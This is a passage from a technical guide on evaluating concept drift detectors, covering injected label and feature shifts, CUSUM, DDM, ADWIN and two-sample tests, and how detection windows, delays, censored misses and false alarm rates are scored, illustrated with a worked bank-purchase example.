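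Souza and colleagues describe Indrė Žliobaitė's proposed compromise of reordering the data in a controlled way that keeps neighbouring items similar. An evaluator can also inject the same shifts into an unshuffled record from a period that seems stable. If the detector raises many more alarms before an injected shift begins than it did on the shuffled data, it is reacting either to ordinary patterns in time or to shifts that nobody recorded.

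### A label swap in a stream of 10,000 items

Suppose a bank's model sorts purchases into categories such as groceries, travel and leisure, and that 20 percent of purchases are travel. The evaluator shuffles 10,000 purchases and draws a starting point for the change between purchases 5,000 and 8,000, in this case 6,200. After that point, the correct category for every travel purchase is "leisure", while the amounts and shops don't change. About 760 of the remaining 3,800 purchases therefore have a different correct category.

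Before the shift, the model is wrong about 10 percent of purchases in every category. Afterwards, it still answers "travel" for 90 percent of the relabelled purchases, and all those answers are now wrong. If half of its old mistakes on travel purchases were "leisure", these have become correct, so it is wrong about 95 percent of this group. The overall error rate becomes

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95% = 27%

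The number of errors per 100 purchases rises from about 10 to about 27. The normal fluctuation is around 3, so a detector that counts errors should react within 100 purchases. It has limited time to do so, because the error rate falls again as the model learns the new labels. A detector that uses only the inputs can't find this shift.

If the same swap takes place gradually over 1,000 purchases, the probability of relabelling is 25 percent after the first 250, and the error rate has risen only to about 14 percent. About 6 purchases have new labels at that point, compared with 50 in the abrupt version.

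The evaluator should save the onset, the width and a record of which labels changed. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* stores three values for every row: whether the shift could reach it, how large the expected change was, and whether the label actually flipped. A sham version is also worth running. In it, the program goes through the same steps but replaces "travel" with "travel", so any alarm is false.

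### Design faults and how to spot them

**Fixed onsets.** In irithyll's version of SEA, the shifts come by default after 12,500, 25,000 and 37,500 items. A program that raised an alarm every 12,500 items would detect all of them without looking at the data. Developers who tune a detector on such a stream may unintentionally choose settings that suit its timetable. To check for this, the evaluator can move the onsets, or remove the shifts, and see whether the alarms still come at the same points.

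Cerqueira and colleagues randomize when the shift begins, which helps, but a detector can still be tuned to regularities in their test streams. Each stream has exactly one shift, and it never comes in the first half. The test therefore doesn't penalize settings that keep a detector silent for a long time at the start, though such settings could be disastrous in use.

Kriuk's protocol requires stretches without a shift, but a few long streams with no shift at all are better for measuring false alarms. The results table for a test without such streams will have either no column for false alarms or one based on very little data. If a detector stays silent for 300,000 items with no shift, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate is below one per 100,000. A few thousand items are far too few to show this.

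Streams with only harmless changes are useful too. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026) used artificial series to test its method for finding drift in datasets. These included one series without drift and one with a change that the method should not count as drift. The harmless change scored about 0.3, below the cutoff of 0.65.

**Artefacts of the injection.** Sometimes the way an evaluator introduces a shift makes it easier to detect. Cerqueira and colleagues change one class label to another but not the reverse, and two of their datasets, Electricity and the Nebraska weather data, have only two classes. After the change, every item in these two datasets has the same label, which seldom happens in real life. Exchanging the two labels would at least have kept both classes.

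Feature permutation can be just as conspicuous. If humidity values suddenly appear in the air pressure column, a simple range check would find the problem. One detector that monitors the inputs found 96 percent of abrupt permutations but only 1 percent of abrupt filtering shifts. The evaluator can spot such artefacts by running a few crude checks on the stream, such as the range of each column, the list of labels and gaps in the numbering. The test is too easy if these checks find the shift as easily as the system does.

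An injection can also have almost no effect. If a column of zeros and ones is mostly ones, its median is 1, so a filter that removes values above the median removes nothing. The detector is then counted as missing a shift that never took place. Comparing the data before and after the onset, along with the accuracy of a copy of the model that no longer learns, shows whether the injection worked and whether it did any harm.

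**Unrecorded shifts.** If several detectors that work in different ways raise alarms at the same point in a real stream, and the annotations list no shift there, the annotations are probably incomplete. In an unshuffled stream with injected shifts, another sign is a cluster of alarms that stays at the same records even when the evaluator moves the injected shift. The evaluator should find out what happened and correct the annotations, or exclude that stretch for every detector. They should do this before calculating any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to correct only the errors that lower a favoured detector's score.

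A test stream with only abrupt shifts can hide a detector's failure to notice gradual ones, and Kriuk's protocol also requires gradual drift. In the study by Cerqueira and colleagues, the detector ADWIN, which compares the average of recent data with that of older data, had an average recall (roughly the share of shifts it found) of 0.55 for abrupt permutations and 0.10 for gradual ones. An evaluator can check for this weakness by running the same transformation with transitions of several widths. However, a wider transition still only mixes two regimes, and the study's method does not include incremental shifts. To test those, an evaluator can use the INSECTS streams with slowly rising temperatures or a generator such as CaDrift.

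## How detectors notice a change

A detector's design determines which of the shifts in a test stream it can find. Nearly all detectors have the same four parts:

- a monitored signal, which the detector calculates from the stream
- a reference, which describes the signal under normal conditions
- a statistic, which measures how far recent values differ from the reference
- a threshold, above which the detector raises an alarm

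For the bank whose travel purchases turned into "leisure", the signal could be whether the model got each purchase right. The reference would be the normal error rate of 10 percent, the statistic would be the number of errors in the last 100 purchases, and the threshold would be 20 errors. Lowering the threshold makes this detector more sensitive to a rise in errors, but no threshold will let it detect a shift that doesn't change the error rate.

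The reference can stay fixed or move with the stream. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026), who monitor vibrations in industrial compressors, warn that an outdated reference produces persistent false alarms after a regime change, because the new normal conditions keep looking abnormal. A moving reference, such as the previous week's data, avoids this but can hide a slow shift. If the share of purchases made online rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, each week looks like the one before, even though the increase over a year is about 10 points.

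### CUSUM

Page's 1954 scheme is now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) contrasts it with Walter Shewhart's earlier method, which judges each observation by itself. CUSUM adds up the evidence from many observations:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t))), with S₀ = 0

Here f₀(x_t) is the probability of the observation x_t in the old regime, and f₁(x_t) is its probability in the new one. An observation more likely in the new regime raises the sum, and one more likely in the old regime lowers it. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. The sum cannot fall below zero, so later errors don't have to make up for a long good period before they count toward the threshold.

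In the label swap, the error rate rose from 10 to 27 percent. If the bank checks purchases in batches of 20, a batch with k errors adds

k ln(0.27/0.10) + (20 − k) ln(0.73/0.90) ≈ 1.2k − 4.2

The table follows ten batches, with the shift after the sixth and a threshold of 5.

| Batch | Regime | Errors | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Old | 1 | −3.0 | 0 |
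| 3 | Old | 4 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Old | 2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | Old | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | Old | 1 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 7 | New | 5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | New | 4 | +0.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | New | 4 | +0.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | New | 6 | +3.0 | 6.0 (alarm) |

The detection delay is 80 purchases. A rule that tested each batch separately and required an error count three standard deviations above normal, here 7 errors, would not have raised an alarm at any point.

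CUSUM stores only one number and does one addition per observation. If both distributions are known, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022). But the bank seldom knows the new error rate in advance. The formula above equals 1.2(k − 3.5), so the sum tends to rise only if batches average more than 3.5 errors, an error rate of 17.5 percent. If the rate rises to 15 percent, the sum keeps falling back to zero, and only an unlucky run of errors will set off an alarm. The bank could design the detector for a rise to 15 percent instead, but then the sum would climb about 40 percent more slowly after a rise to 27 percent. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes adaptive versions that estimate the new distribution as they run.

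CUSUM can monitor any signal whose distribution is known, and it needs correct answers only when that signal is the model's errors. This version responds only to increases, so the bank would have to run a second sum to detect a fall in errors.

### Control charts for the error rate

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, doesn't require an estimate of the new error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced it in 2004, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i items, DDM calculates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation:

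s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then uses two limits:

- **Warning:** p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min. The system begins to save the incoming items.
- **Alarm:** p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min. The system trains a new model on the items saved since the warning, and the calculation starts again.

If the error rate falls back after a warning, the old model stays in place, so a warning is not yet an alarm. An evaluator who counted warnings as alarms would measure a shorter detection delay and more false alarms.

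In the bank's stream, the labels changed after 6,200 purchases. By then p_min was about 0.10 and s_min about 0.0038, which put the alarm limit at 0.111. If the error rate jumps to 27 percent and stays there, DDM will typically give a warning after about 140 more purchases and raise an alarm after about 290. If the labels had changed after only 1,000 purchases, the alarm would have come about 125 purchases later. DDM averages over the whole regime, so its average rises more slowly after a long period of low error. Its detection delay therefore depends partly on where in the stream the evaluator places the change.

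DDM needs the correct answer for every item it counts, but it stores only a few numbers besides the items saved after a warning. It is slow to find gradual shifts because each new error barely moves the average. A variant called EDDM instead monitors the distance between errors, which would shrink from 10 purchases to about 4 in the bank's case. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) recommends EDDM for moderately gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, but notes that noise makes EDDM prone to false alarms.

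Gama and colleagues tested DDM mainly by how much it improved the final model. On one artificial stream whose labels reversed, a decision tree ended with an error rate of 49.0 percent without DDM and 8.1 percent with it. The error rate of a perceptron, a much simpler model, fell only from 12.6 to 11.5 percent. These figures depend both on how well DDM detects the shift and on how well each model relearns. Cerqueira and colleagues criticise this kind of test for not separating the two and for not showing when the alarms came.

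Gama and colleagues also ran DDM with a decision tree on census data from a single point in time, and DDM raised no alarms. This is weak evidence that DDM resists false alarms, because it comes from one dataset and DDM did poorly on the unchanged streams in *What Changed?*.

### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", compares recent items directly with older ones. It keeps a window of past values and does the following each time a new value arrives:

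1. It adds the value to the window.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compares the two averages.
3. If the averages at any split differ by more than a limit ε, it raises an alarm and removes the oldest values until no split exceeds the limit.

The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a shift. In the simplest version, for values between 0 and 1, the limit is

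ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ sets how readily ADWIN raises false alarms. Small parts have unreliable averages, so those averages have to differ by more before ADWIN reports a change.

With δ = 0.002, ADWIN would need about 300 purchases after the bank's label swap to detect it if 6,200 purchases came before the swap, and about 345 if only 1,000 did. A long history slows DDM but slightly helps ADWIN, because ADWIN can compare the new purchases as a separate group with a well-measured old average. Common implementations also use the signal's variance and react sooner than this simple formula implies.

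ADWIN doesn't require the user to supply a reference sample or the size of the change. Correct answers are necessary only if the monitored signal depends on them, as the model's errors do. ADWIN uses more memory and computation than CUSUM, but implementations limit both by storing totals for blocks of values and testing only the splits between blocks.

A gradual shift is harder for ADWIN to detect because no single split separates two clearly different periods. If the model keeps learning during the transition, its error rate may never rise much. Both effects probably contributed to ADWIN's low recall for gradual permutations. In its basic form, ADWIN also raises an alarm when the average error rate falls, so a new model that is still improving can trigger an alarm without any shift.

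Several other detectors also compare two periods. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), SEED adopts ADWIN's approach of comparing two parts of a window, while STEPD uses a statistical test for equal proportions to compare recent accuracy with overall accuracy.

### Comparing input distributions

A detector can notice a change without knowing the correct answers by comparing inputs. It keeps a reference sample from normal conditions, collects a batch of recent inputs, and runs a two-sample test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value is at or below a chosen level α, often 0.05, the detector raises an alarm.

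For a numerical feature such as the amount of a purchase, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of values no greater than x. If 40 percent of the reference purchases and 55 percent of the recent ones cost 20 dollars or less, D is at least 0.15. With 100 recent purchases and a very large reference sample, the test raises an alarm at α = 0.05 once D exceeds about 0.136.

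Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 14 independent features, each tested at 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of features, so each test needs a p-value of about 0.0036 or less. This raises the required gap from 0.136 to about 0.178, so the gap of 0.15 in the purchase amounts no longer sets off an alarm. Alibi Detect's *Background*, a guide for users of a drift-detection library, warns that if the features are related, the correction can push the false alarm rate far below the intended level. The detector then misses more shifts than necessary.

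Some monitoring tools use a fixed limit instead of a p-value. The population stability index (PSI) sorts values into bins and adds up (q − p) ln(q/p), where p and q are the shares of reference and recent items in each bin. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no shift. With the usual PSI limit of 0.2, batches of 50 items set off an alarm every day, while batches of 200 set one off on an average of 1.6 days. False alarms are expected with the smaller batches because, with ten bins and 50 items, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18 for each feature. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms for other detectors, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so the study is useful evidence about PSI but not about the correction.

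Separate tests can also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of a bank's purchases are online and half are small, and at first the online purchases are the small ones. If the online purchases then become the large ones, both shares stay at one half and neither test finds a change. A multivariate test such as maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, examines all features together. It uses a function k that measures how similar two items are:

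MMD² = average k(recent, recent) + average k(reference, reference) − 2 × average k(recent, reference)

The MMD value is near zero if items resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own. To get a p-value, the detector repeatedly reshuffles the labels "recent" and "reference", much as the context-aware test does. This takes much more computation, and the result depends on k. In Singh's experiments, MMD with default settings almost never found a shift in the age column alone, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found the larger shifts on up to 90 percent of days. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well overall as multivariate ones.

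Two-sample tests also can't run until a batch of data has been collected, and some need larger batches than others. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested detectors on a switch from one collection of aerial images to another. The Cramér–von Mises test, which measures differences across the whole distribution, detected the shift reliably even in the smallest batches. A detector based on the Hellinger distance rarely detected it until the batches were larger. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that a classifier trained to tell old items from new ones was a poor detector with 100 items or fewer.

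For images and text, the detector usually compresses each input to a short list of numbers before testing. Alibi Detect advises developers to train the compression on data that isn't in the reference sample. Otherwise the compression may fit that sample too closely, and ordinary new data will look different from it.

### Shifts that inputs or errors cannot reveal

No improvement in two-sample tests would help them find the bank's label swap. Suppose a detector decides whether to raise an alarm using only a batch of inputs. The swap changes the correct answers but not the distribution of the inputs, so the detector receives the same kinds of batches, equally often, before and after the onset. Therefore

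P(alarm after the swap) = P(alarm before the swap)

The right-hand side is the false alarm rate per batch. A detector that raises a false alarm in 5 percent of batches will also raise an alarm by chance in 5 percent of batches after the swap.

Nothing a fixed model calculates from its inputs, including its predictions and confidence, can reveal a change in p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, if the distribution of inputs stays the same. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves this for scores that estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Sanderink then combined such scores over 10,000 photographs and measured how often a changed set scored higher than an unchanged one. The result was 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500, the same as guessing, when only the labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance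 Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise found that none of its label-free measures moved when only p(y | x) changed.

The outcomes of a model's predictions can reveal problems that can't be detected from its inputs. Sanderink also studied a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks. Combined error estimates scored about 0.55 at picking out days when the model did badly, barely better than chance, but an index of how well its recent rankings had turned out scored 0.72.

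Real changes in p(y | x) often affect the inputs too. If thieves start placing small grocery orders, the number of these orders may rise, and a detector that monitors the inputs could find that increase. Detection then depends on this side effect, which the evaluator can remove by keeping the overall mix of purchases constant.

Detectors that monitor errors can also miss a change if errors rise in one group and fall in another. Suppose half of all purchases are online, and the model's error rate is 10 percent both online and in shops. If the rate rises to 15 percent online and falls to 5 percent in shops, the overall rate is still 10 percent. CUSUM, DDM and ADWIN would receive the same kind of error sequence as before, so they could detect the change only by chance.

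A model's error rate can also rise because the mix of inputs changes, even if the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If a model is wrong about 5 percent of grocery purchases and 20 percent of travel purchases, its overall error rate is 10 percent when a third of purchases are travel and 14 percent when 60 percent are. Whether an alarm is correct in this case depends on whether the evaluator lists the shift toward travel as a change.

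*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, and the reverse. The 2023 survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* concludes that monitoring a model's loss is generally unsuitable for finding drift. Iovine and colleagues would accept this limitation, since they want alarms only when performance gets worse.

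| Shift | Detector that uses only inputs | Detector that uses only the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel purchases become "leisure", with the same inputs | Cannot find it | Can find it |
| Online shopping grows, with the same error rate | Can find it | Cannot find it |
| Customers buy more travel, which the model often gets wrong | Can find it | Can find it |
| Errors rise online and fall in shops, with the same inputs and overall error rate | Cannot find it | Cannot find it |

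The two kinds of detector would miss the last shift even if the bank ran both. To find it, the bank has to monitor the error rate separately for online and shop purchases, which requires correcting for the extra tests and leaves less data for each test.

### Systems without a separate detector

Some systems cope with shifts without detecting them. Suppose a bank retrains its model after every purchase, using the latest 1,000 purchases. Once the label swap begins, new examples gradually replace old ones, so roughly half of the travel examples have the new label after about 500 purchases, and all of them do after 1,000. The model has then adapted completely without ever signalling a change. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) points out that a system can minimise its expected errors without identifying when changes occur.

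By Kriuk's definition, this model has a detection rate of zero and no false alarms. Its response latency is undefined because that measurement starts at a detection. Counting the model's updates as alarms would make nearly all of the alarms false, since it updates after every purchase whether or not conditions have changed. It is better to record that the system raised no alarms and to measure its recovery separately, for example as the time from onset until the error rate is back within two percentage points of normal. This recovery time corresponds to the total latency, which an evaluator can measure without an alarm.

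A model that recovers quickly from a change still needs alarms. If a broken data feed stops delivering fraud reports, a model that keeps retraining will learn to predict that there is no fraud. It will adapt very well to the faulty data but miss real fraud, and without an alarm nobody will be warned.

Other systems have detectors inside the model. *Hoeffding adaptive trees for multi-label classification on data streams* (2024) describes a decision tree with an ADWIN detector at every node. When a detector gives a warning, the tree starts growing a replacement branch, and it switches to the new branch if that branch has significantly lower error. The tree detects changes, but its operators will not know about them unless the software records the signals. A tree with hundreds of nodes can produce many local signals, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether a signal from one node counts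 as an alarm for the whole system.

A self-updating model can also change the results of an external detector. Iovine and colleagues ran the same detectors on one artificial stream with gradual shifts, first with an ordinary Hoeffding tree, which grows as data arrive, and then with an adaptive one. DDM missed 40 percent of the shifts with the ordinary tree and 80 percent with the adaptive one, perhaps because the adaptive tree adapted before enough errors built up. ADWIN's miss rate rose from 20 to 30 percent, but CUSUM's fell from 40 to 30. A detection rate for an error-based detector therefore applies only to the detector and base learner that were tested together.

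## Matching alarms to shifts and computing the scores

A test run produces a list of shift onsets and a list of alarms. Before calculating any score, the evaluator needs a rule for matching alarms to shifts, and a different rule can double a detector's score.

Suppose a stream of 10,000 items has abrupt shifts at items 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000, and a detector raises alarms at 1,200, 3,180, 3,300, 6,700 and 9,050. The alarm at 1,200 is false, since nothing had changed yet. The alarm at 6,700 could be a slow response to the shift at 6,000 or a false alarm that happened to follow it. The evaluator can't tell which from the log alone, so they have to decide before the test how late an alarm can come and still count as a detection.

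### The detection window

Iovine and colleagues open a detection window at each onset and close it after a fixed number of items. The earliest alarm inside a window is a true detection, any further alarm in the same window is a repeated alarm, and an alarm outside every window is false. For the example log, this gives:

| Alarm | Window of 500 items | Window of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | False | False |
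| 3,180 | True detection, delay 180 | True detection, delay 180 |
| 3,300 | Repeated | Repeated |
| 6,700 | False, and the shift at 6,000 counts as missed | True detection, delay 700 |
| 9,050 | True detection, delay 50 | True detection, delay 50 |

Some studies set no upper limit on how late a correct alarm can be. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) counts any alarm at or after the change as correct. Cerqueira and colleagues object to a similar rule, under which an alarm counts until the next shift begins, because a detector can then get a perfect score with an unacceptable delay.

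A long window also makes it more likely that a random alarm will count as a detection. If a detector raises alarms at random, on average once every 1,000 items, the chance that at least one falls inside a window of W items is 1 − e^(−W/1,000). That is 39 percent for a window of 500 items, 63 percent for 1,000 and 92 percent for 2,500. With a window of 2,500 items, a detection rate of 90 percent is therefore no better than chance for a detector that raises alarms this often.

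Iovine and colleagues set the window equal to the memory of the simple model whose errors the detectors monitored, because after that many items the model retains nothing from the old regime. Cerqueira and colleagues chose windows of 500 to 2,500 items according to the length of each dataset. Both choices are practical for comparing detectors, but neither depends on how soon an operator needs to know about a change. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2024), in *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors*, came closer when they tested detectors on existing recordings of a small embedded device with injected errors. They assumed the device would fail five seconds after an error began, so a detector had to find the error before then. A bank could likewise work out how many purchases it can process with an outdated model before the losses become serious, and use that number as the window.

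### Where the published rules differ

The same log can get quite different scores under the rule of Cerqueira and colleagues and under that of Iovine and colleagues.

| | Cerqueira and colleagues | Iovine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Window for an abrupt shift | From δ_pre items before the onset to δ_max items after it | From the onset to max_delay items after it |
| Window for a gradual shift | From δ_pre items before the start to δ_max items after the end of the transition | From the start to max_delay items after the start |
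| Repeated alarms | Extra correct alarms in precision and recall, but not in episode recall | Neither correct nor false |
| Overlapping windows | No rule, since each test stream has one shift | The alarm belongs to the earliest shift |

**Gradual shifts.** Suppose a transition starts at item 3,000 and takes 2,000 items, and the evaluator allows a delay of 500 items. Under the rule of Cerqueira and colleagues, the window stays open until item 5,500. Under the rule of Iovine and colleagues, it closes at 3,500, when only a quarter of the incoming items come from the new regime. An alarm at 4,000 is therefore correct under the first rule and false under the second. A short window can close before there is much to detect, but a longer one makes random alarms more likely to count as correct. In the experiments by Cerqueira and colleagues, the transition was as long as the allowed delay, so the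 window was twice as long for gradual shifts as for abrupt ones. When comparing results on the two types, it helps to calculate how often random alarms would count as correct for each.

**Early alarms.** Cerqueira and colleagues credit some alarms raised before the official onset because the event behind a shift may affect the data earlier. They set this allowance to zero for injected shifts, which can't affect the data before the injection. CapyMOA's S-shaped transition is an exception, since some items from the new regime arrive before its official start. A credited early alarm has a negative delay, which lowers the mean delay. The evaluator can count that delay as zero or, better, move the onset to where the data begin to change.

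**Repeated alarms.** Iovine and colleagues don't penalize repeated alarms, because otherwise a detector that signalled the same shift five times would seem to have raised four false alarms. But repeats can do harm. If the bank retrains its model after every alarm, the alarm at 3,300 makes it throw away a model that has learned from only 120 new purchases. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports repeated alarms as a separate count, alongside the delay and the number of alarms before the shift. This is probably the best solution, since the harm depends on what the operator does after a repeated alarm.

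The last two shifts in the smaller abrupt INSECTS stream are at records 38,682 and 39,510, so with a window of 1,000 records, their windows overlap between 39,510 and 39,682. Suppose a detector finds the earlier shift at 38,800 and raises another alarm at 39,600. The second alarm is probably a response to the later shift, but the rule of Iovine and colleagues assigns it to the earlier one and counts it as a repeat. The later shift then counts as missed unless the detector raises another alarm after 39,682. The evaluator can avoid this problem by making the window shorter than the smallest gap between shifts.

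If a detector examines items in batches, one batch may contain items from both before and after the shift. *Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) excludes these mixed batches from both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The evaluator should measure the delay up to the end of the batch that set off the alarm, since the detector could not have reacted before that batch was full.

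### Detection rate and delay

Once each alarm has a label, the two basic scores are:

detection rate = detected shifts / all shifts

mean delay = sum of the delays of detected shifts / number of detected shifts

Many papers call the mean delay "mean time to detect" (MTD) and report the missed detection rate (MDR), which is 1 minus the detection rate. With a window of 500, the example detector has a detection rate of 2/3 and a mean delay of (180 + 50)/2 = 115 items. With a window of 1,000, the detection rate is 3/3 and the mean delay is (180 + 700 + 50)/3 = 310 items. The longer window makes the detector seem more reliable but slower, although its alarms are the same.

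To compare streams with different windows, Iovine and colleagues divide the mean delay by the length of the window:

MTD_norm = MTD / max_delay

This gives 115/500 = 0.23 for the shorter window and 310/1,000 = 0.31 for the longer one. Scores range from 0 for an alarm at the start of the window to 1 for an alarm at its end. Cerqueira and colleagues use a similar measure, which runs from 0 to 1 only for abrupt shifts, although they describe that as its range in general. For gradual shifts, they measure the delay from the start of the transition but divide it by the time allowed after its end, so an alarm at the last permitted moment in their gradual streams would score 2.

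### Missed shifts

Mean delay can make a detector look fast because it misses the difficult shifts, since the mean includes only detected shifts. Suppose an evaluator tests two detectors on ten easy and ten hard shifts, with a window of 500 items. Both detectors find each easy shift after 50 items. Detector A misses all the hard shifts, while detector B finds each of them after 450 items. Detector A's mean delay is 50 items and detector B's is 250, although B was no slower than A on any shift.

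The usual precaution is to report the misses as well. *Empirical Transfer Operators* averages the delay over runs with at least one alarm after the change and gives the number of misses separately. Puccetti and Ceccarelli report both the average delay and the share of attacks detected, since a missed attack has no delay to measure. Readers can then see the problem with detector A, but they still don't know how to weigh a shorter delay against a lower detection rate.

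*Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (Miyagawa and Ebihara, 2026) adapts a solution from medicine. When a study ends, some patients are still alive, and researchers know only that each has survived at least that long. Leaving these patients out would make the average survival time too short, so statisticians keep them in the calculation as "censored" cases. Similarly, if a detector raises no alarm within 500 items of a shift, its delay is unknown but longer than 500 items.

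The calculation uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for survival data:

1. For each shift, record the delay. If the detector missed the shift, record how long the evaluator watched for an alarm.
2. Put the observed delays in order. At each delay t_j, count the shifts detected at that moment, d_j, and the shifts that were still undetected and under observation just before it, n_j.
3. Estimate the probability that a shift is still undetected after t items, S(t), by multiplying the factors (1 − d_j/n_j) for all delays up to t.
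4. Take the area under S(t), up to the longest observation, as the mean delay.

Applied to the log with a window of 500, the method treats the delays as 50, 180 and "more than 500". All three shifts are undetected for the first 50 items, so S is 1. It then drops to 2/3 until item 180, and to 1/3 until item 500. The area is

50 × 1 + 130 × 2/3 + 320 × 1/3 ≈ 243

This is more than twice the original mean of 115. It is still an underestimate, because the calculation stops at 500 items and the missed shift may have taken much longer to find. For the two detectors with the hard and easy shifts, the method gives 275 items for A and 250 for B, so B now ranks higher.

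In these examples, counting every miss as a delay of 500 items would have given the same answers. The Kaplan–Meier estimator is more useful if some recordings end early. If the example stream had stopped at item 9,030, only 30 items would have followed the shift at 9,000. The mean over detected shifts would be 180. Counting the two undetected shifts as delays of 500 and 30 would give 237, which treats the end of the recording as a detection after 30 items. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 340, because the shift at 9,000 drops out of the calculation after 30 items without counting as detected.

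Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that cutting recordings short biases their estimate no more than it biases the usual average. They also tested the method on 51,326 recordings of phone users doing activities such as walking and sitting, ranging from 1 to 54,401 data points long. The usual averages became unstable at high thresholds, where detectors often reached the end of a recording without raising an alarm. The new estimates varied less because they used the same number of recordings at every threshold.

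The method assumes that when a recording ends is unrelated to how long the detector would have taken, and Miyagawa and Ebihara advise against it when so many cases are censored that little information remains. It also handles only one shift per recording and leaves out recordings in which the first alarm came too early. To use it on the example log, the evaluator therefore has to treat each shift as a separate recording and leave out the alarm at 1,200, counting it elsewhere.

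### False alarms and their denominators

To calculate a standard false positive rate, the evaluator must count true negatives, the times when the detector correctly raises no alarm. In a stream, this count depends on how the evaluator divides up time.

In the example, the three windows of 500 items cover 1,500 items and leave 8,500 on which any alarm is false. The detector raised two alarms there. If each item is counted separately, there are 8,498 true negatives and the false positive rate is 0.02 percent. If items are counted in batches of 100, there are 83 true negatives and the rate is 2.4 percent. With batches of 500, there are 15 and the rate is 12 percent. Accuracy also uses true negatives and is even less informative. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 9,997 of the 10,000 items.

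Batches are a reasonable unit if the detector makes one decision per batch. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, divide the number of batches with a false alarm by the number of batches before the shift. But each of their synthetic streams had only two batches before the shift, so the rate for a single run could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Their airline delay data also had only two test days before the shift, Wednesday and Thursday, so the best detector's false positive rate of 0.5 means it raised a false alarm on one of them.

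Others avoid true negatives altogether. Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per fixed number of items, while Iovine and colleagues report the share of non-repeated alarms that are false. Haug and colleagues do the same with all alarms, including repeats that fall inside a window. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, uses the inverse of MTFA, the mean time between consecutive false alarms. All of these appear in the literature as a "false alarm rate" or under a similar name, and for the example log with a window of 500 they give very different figures:

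| False alarms divided by | Calculation | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 2/5 | 0.40 | Haug and colleagues |
| Non-repeated alarms | 2/4 | 0.50 | Iovine and colleagues |
| Thousands of items | 2/10 | 0.20 | Cerqueira and colleagues |
| Batches of 500 outside the windows | 2/17 | 0.12 | Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, adapted to several shifts |
| Items between false alarms (one gap) | 1/5,500 | 0.0002 | Komorniczak |
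| Test streams, counting at most one false alarm in each | 1/1 | 1.00 | *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* |

A measure's denominator isn't always clear from its name. Puccetti and Ceccarelli define their false positive rate as false alarms divided by all alarms, but explain a limit of 0.01 as one false positive in 100 data points. These limits are very different for a detector that seldom raises an alarm.

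A rate per alarm also depends on how many shifts the evaluator put into the stream. Suppose a detector finds every shift and raises two false alarms per 10,000 items. In a test stream with three shifts per 10,000 items, two of every five alarms are false. If the bank's real transactions contain only one shift per 100,000 items, the detector will raise 20 false alarms for each correct one. If the data are otherwise similar, the rate per item is the same in both cases, so it is a better guide to how many false alarms the bank's staff will have to handle.

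### Precision, recall and F1

Many papers use scores from information retrieval. Let TP be the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed shifts. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Cerqueira and colleagues count every alarm inside a window as a true positive. With a window of 500, the log has three correct alarms, two false ones and one missed shift, which gives a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.67. Recall is higher than the detection rate of 2/3 because the shift at 3,000 counts twice. They therefore add episode recall, which counts each shift once and equals the detection rate.

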